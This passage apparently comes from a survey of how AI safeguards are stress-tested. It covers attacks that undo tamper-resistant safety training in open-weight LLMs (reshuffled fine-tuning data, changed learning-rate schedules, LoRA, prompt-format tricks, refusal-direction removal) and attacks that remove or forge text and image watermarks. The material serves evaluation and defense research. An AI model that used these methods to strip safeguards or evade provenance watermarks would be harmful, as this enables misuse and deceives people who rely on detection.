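where θ stands for the original weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, E for the average over attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the weight of each part. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. An exact gradient would have to account for every step the attacker took. TAR instead computes the gradient on the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

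The first version of the paper reported tests against 28 attackers and resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps. The conference version reports 26 attackers and resistance to hundreds of steps. In that version's biology results, TAR's accuracy on the WMDP questions averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for a model with no defense. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR lowered scores on general knowledge outside the restricted subjects by an average of 10.6 points.

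TAR's designers had added some of the 28 attackers during development, after those attackers broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defense, but it means the designers had already used some of the final tests to fix problems, and passing those is weaker evidence than passing new ones.

### Running the same attack five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began by repeating the designers' own attacks. For RepNoise, they kept the released model, attack data, settings, code and harmfulness classifier, and randomized only the order of the training examples. The original code had used a fixed order and generated replies without randomness, so every run gave the same result.

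They ran each attack five times, shuffling the data differently each time. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. With shuffling turned off, they reproduced the published scores. Those scores were accurate, but they came from one ordering of the data, and an attacker can try others.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, again five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, not far from the original model's 71%. Qi and colleagues tested a revised model that Tamirisa and colleagues released later, so the comparison with the published figures may not be exact.

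The TAR code specified shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that a software library it used could switch the shuffling off or replace the tester's random seed, the number that determines the order. A tester who reruns an attack with a new seed should check that the order has really changed. The conference version of the TAR paper reports averages over three repeats of each attack. An attacker would keep only the best model, so the most successful run is a better measure of security than the average.

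Repeating the attack takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that the largest RepNoise attack takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. That is probably a few minutes on the single Nvidia H100 processor they used.

### Changing the training code

Next, Qi and colleagues ran the attacks on RepNoise with the same model, data and main settings, but replaced the designers' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks now succeeded consistently, and RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model.

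A mistake in the original code is probably part of the explanation. Training programs add filler to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The original attack trained the model to predict this filler along with the questions and answers, while the new one trained it only on the answers.

Qi and colleagues also sampled the model's words with some randomness, whereas the original code always took the most likely word. This could explain some of the difference between the two programs. The conclusion about RepNoise does not depend on this difference in sampling, because they attacked the defended and undefended models with the same new code and found them equally vulnerable.

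Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used both to train RepNoise and to attack it. This overlap might have helped either the attack or the defense, so its effect on the original scores is unclear. They kept the overlap in their main tests to stay close to the original evaluation.

Switching programs had a similar effect on TAR. The attacks became more stable and generally recovered more of the knowledge.

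### Small changes to the attack

One of the original attacks on TAR worked only some of the time. Qi and colleagues kept the same data, number of steps and amount of compute, and changed only the learning rate schedule, so that the rate rose more gradually at the start and fell toward the end. The new version restored most of the lost accuracy every time.

Qi and colleagues found this change by examining how the defense worked. During the original attack, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the model's error rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights broke the model before the attack could teach it anything. A gentler start avoided the jumps, so if they are right, TAR's resistance depended partly on attackers training carelessly.

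Tamirisa and colleagues had encountered a similar problem during development. With their first choice of L_TR, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They switched to a loss that kept working throughout the simulated attack. Qi and colleagues' result suggests that this solved the problem for the attacks used in training but not for attacks in general.

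The original paper had already tested another variation, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which saves memory by training a small number of added weights and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA, the most common form, largely broke TAR, and their conference version acknowledges "varying robustness" to such methods. Qi and colleagues confirmed the result and complained that the original paper's main claims gave it little emphasis.

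The way the paper summarized its tests made this weakness hard to see, because only two of the 28 attackers used LoRA. Suppose those two restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%. The average would be

(2 × 70 + 26 × 25) / 28 ≈ 28%,

which looks like a nearly perfect defense, although anyone could defeat it by choosing LoRA. The number 28 also exaggerates how varied the tests were. Twenty of the attackers in the biology tests fine-tuned on the same data with different settings.

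No evaluator can try every setting, so Qi and colleagues ask designers either to search widely or to state exactly which attacks their claim covers, as manufacturers do when they rate safes against particular tools.

### Asking the questions in another format

Qi and colleagues also found knowledge in the first released TAR model without retraining it. They asked it the same WMDP questions in Llama 3's usual chat format instead of plain text. Since the model now tended to reply in sentences, they had GPT-4o and human readers pick out its answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%.

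This changed both the format and the scoring, so either could have been responsible. A narrower test kept the plain questions and the original scoring and added only the marker that usually starts this model's input. TAR's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's rose only from 71.1% to 73.2%. Leaving out the marker had therefore hidden a good deal of the knowledge that remained in the TAR model. Trying a few formats takes almost no computing, and an evaluator could do it before the other tests in this section.

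Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found many biology texts in the data that TAR was supposed to leave alone. They removed those texts and trained the revised model, which stayed near 25% in every format. But the revised model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score that is higher when another language model, GPT-2, assigns the replies a lower probability. It was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the revised one.

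### Side effects that the original tests missed

In its weapons experiments, the TAR paper measured general ability with MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues tested the same released models on more kinds of tasks. Both TAR models were sensitive to prompt format, so the researchers tried two formats and reported the more favorable result.

| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Revised TAR model |
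|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The disclosed loss of about ten points on multiple-choice questions understated the loss on tasks that require longer answers, where Qi and colleagues found that the models often wrote nonsense. The last row shows that both TAR models also answered more harmful requests than the original did, possibly because the new training had erased part of the old refusal training.

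### Recovering harmful abilities from harmless data

Rosati and colleagues describe RepNoise as removing information about harmful text, and Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR on an unlearning method. These are reasons to test both defenses as Łucki and colleagues tested RMU, by fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples. One was designed to teach the model to play a completely obedient assistant. The other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, chosen because they were likely to weaken safety training. Neither set contained any harmful questions or answers, so the model is unlikely to have learned its harmful answers from them.

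For TAR, they fine-tuned on the biology retain set, and accuracy on the dangerous questions largely recovered. This is a weaker control than the ten examples used on RMU, because the set's 42,426 examples of general biology might teach a model something useful for answering those questions. Deeb and Roger's method of holding out independent facts would have been stricter.

### A standard search for the strongest attack

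These re-tests depended on a few researchers choosing which details to change. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. It takes an open model and an attack, tries 40 configurations, and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful.

The search's only constraint is that the attack may not lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value. Without that limit, the search can select an attack that makes the model much less capable. For example, unconstrained fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

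Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model to be harmful, two imitate users who accidentally damage the safeguards while fine-tuning the model for something harmless, and one alters the model's internal representations while it runs. A grader scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack brought the score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak was usually the strongest attack.

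Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each defended with one of TAR, Circuit Breakers, ReFAT, CRL or LAT. RepNoise was not among the five defenses. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defenses' designers had released. CRL, which builds on Circuit Breakers, had a worst score of 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.88.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About 8 points of that drop came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The constraint doesn't penalize this drop, because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack. Since the grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, part of TAR's apparent resistance may be lower ability.

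Hossain and colleagues also ran the search on defenses they trained themselves. They applied seven methods to three models, using the settings in the original papers, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Some did better against an attacker limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With well-chosen settings, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers and screens their data. It would not stop someone who has downloaded the weights, since harmfulness scores under the full-strength attack were still at least 0.82.

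A full evaluation of one model takes 360 trials, with 40 configurations for each of nine attacks. That is far more than five reruns, but no one has to devise an attack for each defense. The main limitation is that *TamperBench* measured refusal, whereas TAR's central claim concerned knowledge. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether TAR keeps weapons knowledge inaccessible, and the quiz results from Qi and colleagues are better evidence.

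### Attacks that need no training

An attacker with the weights doesn't have to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two methods that need less compute. One removes an internal direction associated with refusing from the model. The other writes the first words of the model's reply so that it begins by complying. Neither requires computing a gradient, and researchers had described both by 2024.

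They applied these attacks to TAR and to SEAM, a 2025 defense that links harmful and harmless abilities during training so that fine-tuning for harm damages the whole model. SEAM works only if the attacker fine-tunes the model, so it has no effect when the harmful abilities are still there and the attacker only has to stop the refusals.

Writing the start of the model's reply raised the attack success rate by only a few points against the 8-billion-parameter models. Removing the refusal direction worked much better. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of this attack, varying the layer and the strength of the change, and counted a request as answered if any version succeeded. They also picked the best versions on one set of requests and tested them on other requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

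| Safeguard | Requests | No attack | Best single version | Best 10 versions | All 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 52% | 68% |

The last column may overstate the attack's success, because an automated judge decided which replies were harmful. With 96 chances per request, even a judge that rarely mistakes a safe reply for a harmful one could produce many false successes. This hardly matters for SEAM, since a single version chosen in advance already succeeded on most requests in both sets. It matters more for TAR, because a single version barely beat no attack on BeaverTails. The figures for TAR are also inconsistent, as Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% on a third set of requests, HarmBench, for what they describe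 as the same search.

TAR therefore resisted this attack better than SEAM did. But Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves, and they trained TAR against much shorter simulated attacks than the original version faced, so their results are weak evidence about the models that Tamirisa and colleagues released. As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose including the removal of refusal directions in the safeguard's training. This reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

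*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also calls for broader testing. It argues that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. The three models it tests include a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers built in safety from the start of training.

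### Fine-tuning for harm before release

Developers can run the fine-tuning attack themselves before they publish a model. OpenAI did so in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models it was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the safeguards would fail and asked how dangerous the model would then be.

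They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology problems, which it could use a web browser to solve, and separately on computer-hacking exercises.

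Overall, the resulting models were weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model from a Chinese company. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

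Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so they probably overstated how much harmful capability gpt-oss added. On the other hand, published weights stay available, and later attackers may have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. The study also could not settle how much risk is acceptable. But its conclusion didn't depend on a refusal safeguard surviving the attack, so the failures of RepNoise and TAR would not have undermined it. The study also shows that a developer can run a much stronger attack than most academic designers run on their own defenses.

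### Tamper-resistant defenses that would have been flagged

Qi and colleagues showed that repeating the fine-tuning attack would have been enough to flag RepNoise. They changed only the order of the data, and the claim of tamper resistance failed at two of the three learning rates that Rosati and colleagues had tested. The disclosure about high learning rates doesn't cover these failures, because both rates were within the range where RepNoise was supposed to work. The results with new training code and with harmless examples strengthen the case against RepNoise.

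The claim that TAR resists fine-tuning would probably have failed the same test. The evidence is nearly as strong, apart from the change to a revised model. LoRA's success had already been disclosed, but the gentler learning-rate schedule revealed a failure that had not been. Changing the format would have flagged the claim that the first TAR model withholds weapons knowledge, but not the same claim about the revised model. The claim that TAR preserves harmless abilities fails for both models, although Tamirisa and colleagues had disclosed a smaller loss. These judgments depend little on hindsight, since shuffled data, standard training software, LoRA and gradual learning rates were all routine by 2024.

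Testing SEAM against a wider class of attacks would have flagged it if its designers claimed that it makes open weights safe from misuse in general. This is an inference, because Kuo and colleagues attacked their own version of SEAM. Their results wouldn't contradict a claim limited to harmful fine-tuning. Circuit Breakers also did badly in *TamperBench*, but its designers offered it as a defense against jailbreaks, so its failure after fine-tuning doesn't contradict their claim. The same caution applies to Booster and other methods whose designers had weaker attackers in mind.

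## Testing a watermark with knowledge of the scheme and access to its detector

An attacker needs a model's weights to undo a safeguard such as TAR, but may be able to remove a watermark with only one marked text and a program that rewrites it. Attackers who also know how the scheme works can remove the watermark with fewer changes to the text, and those who can query the detector may be able to forge a watermark.

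### How a green list marks a text

Many text watermarks build on the green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced. Before the model writes each token, the scheme does the following:

1. It feeds the previous token, together with a secret key in the private version, into a function whose output looks random.
2. It uses that output to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
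3. It adds a constant to the model's score for every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

The bonus matters only where several words would fit. After "Barack", a model will almost certainly write "Obama" even if that token is red, so predictable passages are only weakly watermarked.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the lists, counts the green tokens g among all T tokens, and calculates

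z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is its standard deviation. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If it contains 140, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. If someone rewrites the text and 112 green tokens are left, z falls to about 1.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. Their detector would flag the original and miss the rewrite.

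The scheme can also derive each list from several preceding tokens. The follow-up paper *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) calls the number of tokens h. Unigram, a later scheme, instead uses one fixed green list for everything the model writes.

### SynthID and image watermarks

Google's SynthID marks both text and images, by different methods. The text version chooses each token through a tournament, described in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026). The model draws a set of candidate tokens, and a keyed function gives each one a score of 0 or 1. The higher scorer in each pair advances, and a new function scores the next round, until one token is left. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the text. Marked text should average more than the 0.5 expected by chance. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic has announced that future Claude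 models will use a version of it, according to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026).

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that adds an invisible pattern to a finished image and a second network that detects it. Because the pattern is added after the image is generated, the method works with any image generator. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025.

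Other schemes build the mark into the generation process. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading hide a pattern in the starting noise, and their detectors run the process backward to recover it. Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so every picture the model makes carries the mark.

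### Four kinds of additional access

The weakest attacker has some marked content and tools for altering it. An evaluator can grant four further kinds of access:

- Knowledge of the algorithm, but not the key. The attacker can work out which edits disturb the mark most.
- Queries to the generator. The attacker can collect marked outputs and look for patterns in them.
- Queries to the detector. The attacker can try an edit and see whether it worked.
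- The weights of a model that embeds the mark. The attacker can run or change the model without supervision.

In the 200-token example, knowing the lists would reduce the number of changes an attacker needs from about 30 to six, assuming each list depends only on the previous token. Changing one token can then change its own color and the color of the next one. The attacker has to get from 140 green tokens down to 128, just below the threshold. With the lists, the attacker can choose changes that turn two green tokens red at once, so six are enough. Without them, each of the two tokens has a 50% chance of being green after the change, compared with 70% before, so each change removes only 0.4 green tokens on average.

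Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker without the key can still infer the lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which others in marked text. They estimated that tabulating every list by brute force takes V^(1+h) tokens submitted to the detector, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens that determine each list. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for h = 3. For a fixed list like Unigram's, where h = 0, it is 50,000.

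But an attacker who only wants to shift the count of green tokens doesn't need complete lists. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues presented watermark stealing, an automated attack that learns the approximate rules from the generator's outputs. The attacker can then favor red tokens to remove the mark or green tokens to forge it. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such attacks usually rely on knowing how the scheme embeds its mark. A tester should therefore give the attacker the algorithm and many queries to the generator.

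A larger h makes the lists harder to learn but the watermark easier to damage, because changing one token disturbs the lists for the next h tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of 2 or 3 for the simple version of their scheme. They also suggested picking one of several secret keys at random for each text, so that the patterns cancel out when an attacker averages over many texts.

Access to the weights makes most removal tests pointless. The green-list bonus is not in the weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out. They can likewise replace a pattern in the starting noise with ordinary noise. Stable Signature's mark is in the weights, but someone who has them can retrain or replace the part that adds it. Gowal and colleagues expect that once a watermarking model is public, removal will be so easy that forgery becomes the more relevant threat.

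### Conditions for a successful removal

Removal counts only if the content keeps its quality, and researchers define quality in different ways. For a prompt x, a marked response y and an altered response y′, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define the success rate as the probability that

the detector misses y′, and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y),

where Q measures how good a response is. A student who needs an essay doesn't care whether y′ makes the same points as y, provided it gets the same grade. Diaa and colleagues set a different condition, that the altered text must preserve the content of the original. This suits an attacker who wants to publish a particular report without the mark.

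Requiring attacks to preserve a text's content more than halved the success rate of Diaa and colleagues' most powerful attacker, who had the detector and its secret key. The attacker evaded detection on 85.4% of texts marked by a scheme the researchers had designed, but only 46.5% of those evasions preserved at least 90% of the content by their automated measure, so the success rate was 39.7%.

The rewriting tool also has to be weaker than the model that wrote the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that someone with an equally good unwatermarked model could use it to write the text directly. An evaluation that uses a much better model to rewrite a small model's output therefore overstates what the attacker gains.

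*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that attackers who want to deny that an image came from an AI system must also hide the removal. It tested several kinds of image-watermark removal and found that they consistently left detectable traces. A detector for removal tools could therefore catch someone even if the watermark detector no longer finds a mark in their image. This does not support the original claim that the watermark withstands removal, because the mark is gone, but it may help a platform that looks for both signals.

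### The impossibility argument in *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark resists every attacker with limited computing power who wants to keep the quality of the content. A weak one resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

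- The attacker can judge how good a response is, at least up to the quality of the marked model's own output.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality, and enough of them can lead from one good response to any other.

The attack makes a small change to the watermarked response, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the result depends on the prompt but no longer on the original response, so it no longer depends on the secret key either. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than to flag text written without the key, and that false-positive rate has to be low for the detector to be useful. The attacker does not need to know the key or even which scheme the model uses.

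They tested the attack on text from Llama-2-7B, using a small model to propose replacement words and GPT-3.5 or a reward model (one trained to score responses) to check quality. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4, which played no part in the attack, compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1 and slightly preferred the originals, with averages of about −0.09 and −0.08. These quality scores cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so we can't tell from them whether the texts on which it failed were also worse.

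Whether the theorem applies in practice depends on its assumptions. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker can judge the quality of a response by arguing that checking a response is easier than writing one. This is plausible for a school essay, but less so for a specialist report that a weak model would misjudge. They defend the assumption that small changes can lead from one good response to others by pointing out that watermarking also needs many good responses to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker can't vary it, but the model can't watermark it either. This shows that alternatives exist, but not that small changes can connect them all, or in how many steps. The proof needs a limit on the number of steps, and in practice making that many changes could take a lot of computation.

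The result leaves weak watermarks possible. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues suggest using them to keep generated text out of training data, to trace exact copies, and to make cheating or spreading misinformation harder. The result also lets evaluators ask anyone who claims to have a strong watermark which of the two assumptions fails for their scheme.

### Edits designed to disturb text watermarks

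Kirchenbauer and colleagues supported their robustness claim partly with a calculation. In a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, a 1,000-token text is entirely green. Even with full knowledge of the lists, an attacker who changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which leaves z at about 6.3. They concluded that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. The arithmetic is correct, but a program that rewrites the whole text can easily change that many.

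Other designers often tested with edits that ignored how the scheme worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that testers typically chose the words to change at random. Gowal and colleagues criticize testing image watermarks at fixed strengths, such as a single rotation angle, because a network may be more vulnerable to a small rotation than to a large one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for edits that do more damage per change. Replacing a word with a synonym affects that token and the lists for the next h tokens. Altering one character inside the word can make the software split it into three or more tokens, none of which the model chose, and it also disturbs the following lists. Without access to the detector, they inserted typing errors, invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets at random positions. The table gives the share of watermarks removed from text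 by Llama-3-8B. DIP and Unbias are schemes that adjust word probabilities without a green list. Dipper is a 2023 paraphrasing program that changed about half of the tokens.

| Scheme | Synonyms, 10% of tokens | Characters, 10% of tokens | Synonyms, 50% of tokens | Characters, 50% of tokens | Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 13.6% | 22.6% | 96.8% | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Unigram | 5.6% | 15.6% | 53.7% | 82.9% | 86.3% |
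| SynthID-Text | 10.6% | 18.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 68.0% |
| DIP | 71.9% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Unbias | 74.6% | 77.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 96.3% |

Character changes succeeded more often than synonyms in every row, although at 50% the difference is mostly small. DIP and Unbias lost most of their marks when the tester replaced only one word in ten with a synonym, so they would have failed a simple test. Unigram was the most resistant to random synonyms. But when the attack used word frequency to choose its targets, its success against Unigram at the 50% level rose from 53.7% to 99.6%, while its success against the green-list scheme barely changed. This is probably because Unigram's list is fixed, so a common word that is green in one place is green everywhere.

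Quality is hard to judge here because BLEU, a score based on the word sequences a text shares with the original, penalizes a look-alike letter that no reader would notice as heavily as a glaring typo. BLEU fell from about 0.77 with 10% of tokens altered to about 0.17 with 50%. A detector could convert look-alike letters back before counting, a kind of cleanup that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker can adapt to any fixed cleanup by combining several kinds of change. An evaluator should therefore include the cleanup in the frozen defense and then let the attacker adapt to it.

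Semantic watermarks are meant to survive rewording because they mark the meaning of sentences instead of individual words. In SemStamp, an encoder turns each sentence into a point in a mathematical space, and the key determines which regions are valid. The model redrafts each sentence until it falls in a valid region. The detector counts the sentences in valid regions and applies the same z formula to that count.

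According to Diaa and colleagues, most tests of these schemes used paraphrasers that rewrite one sentence at a time and keep the sentences' order and boundaries. Their attack rewrites the whole text, so it can also reorder, split and merge sentences. At each step it tries several versions and keeps the one whose meaning is farthest from the original, as measured by a public encoder. It has no access to the generator, the detector or the key.

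This attack removed the mark while preserving at least 90% of the content in 32.6% to 47.9% of texts, depending on which of four schemes had marked them. The lowest rate was against SAMark, where Dipper succeeded on 18.7% of texts. The detectors used a lenient threshold that flags 5% of human texts, and a stricter one would probably have missed more of the altered texts. Diaa and colleagues then adapted the attack to their own scheme, k-SwordStamp, and it succeeded on 10.8% of texts, though an outsider may find a better attack.

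### Conflicting results on SynthID-Text

Two 2026 studies disagree sharply about how well SynthID-Text survives paraphrasing. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts that the detector had flagged, and from every flagged green-list and Unigram text. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that its best paraphraser succeeded on only 14% of SynthID texts and 23% of Unigram texts.

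Much of the disagreement probably comes from how Ng and colleagues define success. For Unigram, they require z to fall below 0. After their best attack, the highest z was 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed every text. A threshold of 0 would be useless in practice. Their unmarked texts had an average z of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 1.39, so if the scores were roughly normal, this threshold would have wrongly flagged about a third of them.

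For SynthID, Ng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the average score falls below 0.5, the value expected by chance. An attack that erased every trace of the mark would meet that standard only about half the time. The 14% is therefore weak evidence of how often a usable detector would miss the paraphrased text.

The forensic study has a different weakness. Its version of SynthID detected only 20% of marked texts before any attack and classified most of the rest as uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used an implementation from the same research toolkit, MarkLLM, and found that SynthID's scores separated marked from unmarked text almost perfectly. The low initial detection rate is therefore more likely due to the choice of threshold or texts than to the scheme. In their tests, Dipper removed 62% to 68% of the marks, and a heavier paraphraser called AuthorMist removed 99%.

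Paraphrasing clearly weakens the research version of SynthID-Text, but how much depends on the paraphraser and the threshold. None of these figures measures Google's detector, which may use different settings.

### Regeneration and UnMarker

A regeneration attack passes a watermarked image through another image model, which reconstructs it without the faint details that carry the mark. The attacker needs the image and a public model, but no key, detector or knowledge of the scheme. One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and restores it. Another adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. UnMarker, published in 2025, instead searches for small changes to the image's frequency patterns and doesn't need a second generative model.

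In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks with a new attack of their own, which weakens the link between an image and the starting noise that could have produced it. They tested nine published schemes with 100 images each. Eight of the schemes hide a string of bits, about half of which a detector would recover by chance. For the ninth, Tree-Ring, they measured how many images the detector still flagged at a 1% false-positive rate. They also attacked 20 images marked with SynthID-Image and asked Gemini whether the mark was still there. The quality column gives their combined quality score (higher is better), averaged over the nine schemes.

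| Attack | Time per image | Bits recovered, average of eight schemes | Tree-Ring images flagged | SynthID marks removed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 100% | – | – |
| VAE regeneration | Up to 1 second | 80.2% | 83% | 0 of 20 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion regeneration | Up to 1 second | 78.8% | 78% | 20 of 20 | 3.78 |
| Next-frame prediction | 1 to 5 seconds | 57.5% | 0% | 20 of 20 | 1.58 |
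| UnMarker | Over 700 seconds | 91.8% | 46% | 20 of 20 | 3.02 |
| MarkNull | 5 to 10 seconds | 53.1% | 43% | 20 of 20 | 3.93 |

Next-frame prediction turns the picture into a plausible next frame of a video. It removed every Tree-Ring mark, but it also moved objects and produced by far the worst image quality, so an evaluator who measured only detection would have overrated the attack.

Results varied widely between schemes, which the averages don't show. Diffusion regeneration reduced Stable Signature's bit accuracy to 48.8%, about what guessing would give, but left Gaussian Shading's at 99.7%. MarkNull's average of 53.1% is only about 3 points from chance because results above and below 50% partly cancel out. Its results for individual schemes were about 7 points from chance on average. Whether a detector could still find the watermark depends on the message length and the detection threshold.

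UnMarker's results are weak evidence of what it can do, because Cao and colleagues ran the competing attacks with the settings from their original papers and did not tune them to each scheme. UnMarker spent more than 700 seconds per image on one of the older schemes without damaging a single bit, while simple random noise reduced that scheme's bit accuracy to 85%. A tester seeing this result should suspect the settings before concluding that the watermark is robust. At that speed, UnMarker takes about 19 hours to process 100 images on the Nvidia A100 processor used in the tests, while diffusion regeneration takes less than two minutes for the same number.

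The SynthID-Image test is small, but its result is fairly clear. If an attack removes the mark from all 20 images, its true success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. VAE regeneration serves as a control because it failed to remove the mark, which shows that Gemini could recognize the mark in all 20 images. This independent finding agrees with Gowal and colleagues, who reported making SynthID-Image robust to weak regeneration with VAEs. They also named diffusion models as a regeneration threat but did not claim the same robustness against them.

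### Testing for forgery

A watermark that is hard to remove can be easier to misuse. Suppose someone takes the marked text with 140 green tokens and changes five words so that a harmless statement becomes a libel. By the earlier calculation, the text loses about two green tokens and z is still about 5.4. The detector will correctly find the mark, and readers may conclude that the model wrote the libel. Making the watermark more resistant to small edits cannot prevent this, because the misuse depends on the mark surviving them.

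An attacker with access to a detector can forge a watermark from scratch. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this without knowing the key. They assembled text using exact feedback from a detector and got positive results from all three green-list detectors they tested. Such access is a realistic assumption. They note that California requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio. A provider can limit queries or make the detector's answers less precise, and an evaluator should then test the detector with those limits in place.

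An attacker may need only one marked image to remove or forge an image watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cites an audit of watermarks for image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as language models build text. The auditors could remove or imitate the mark using one marked image, without the model's weights or keys. To guard against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider also keep a compact record of each picture it generates and accept a mark only if the picture matches a record. This second check requires storage and doesn't work for pictures whose records the provider has deleted.

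### Claims that each level of access would have contradicted

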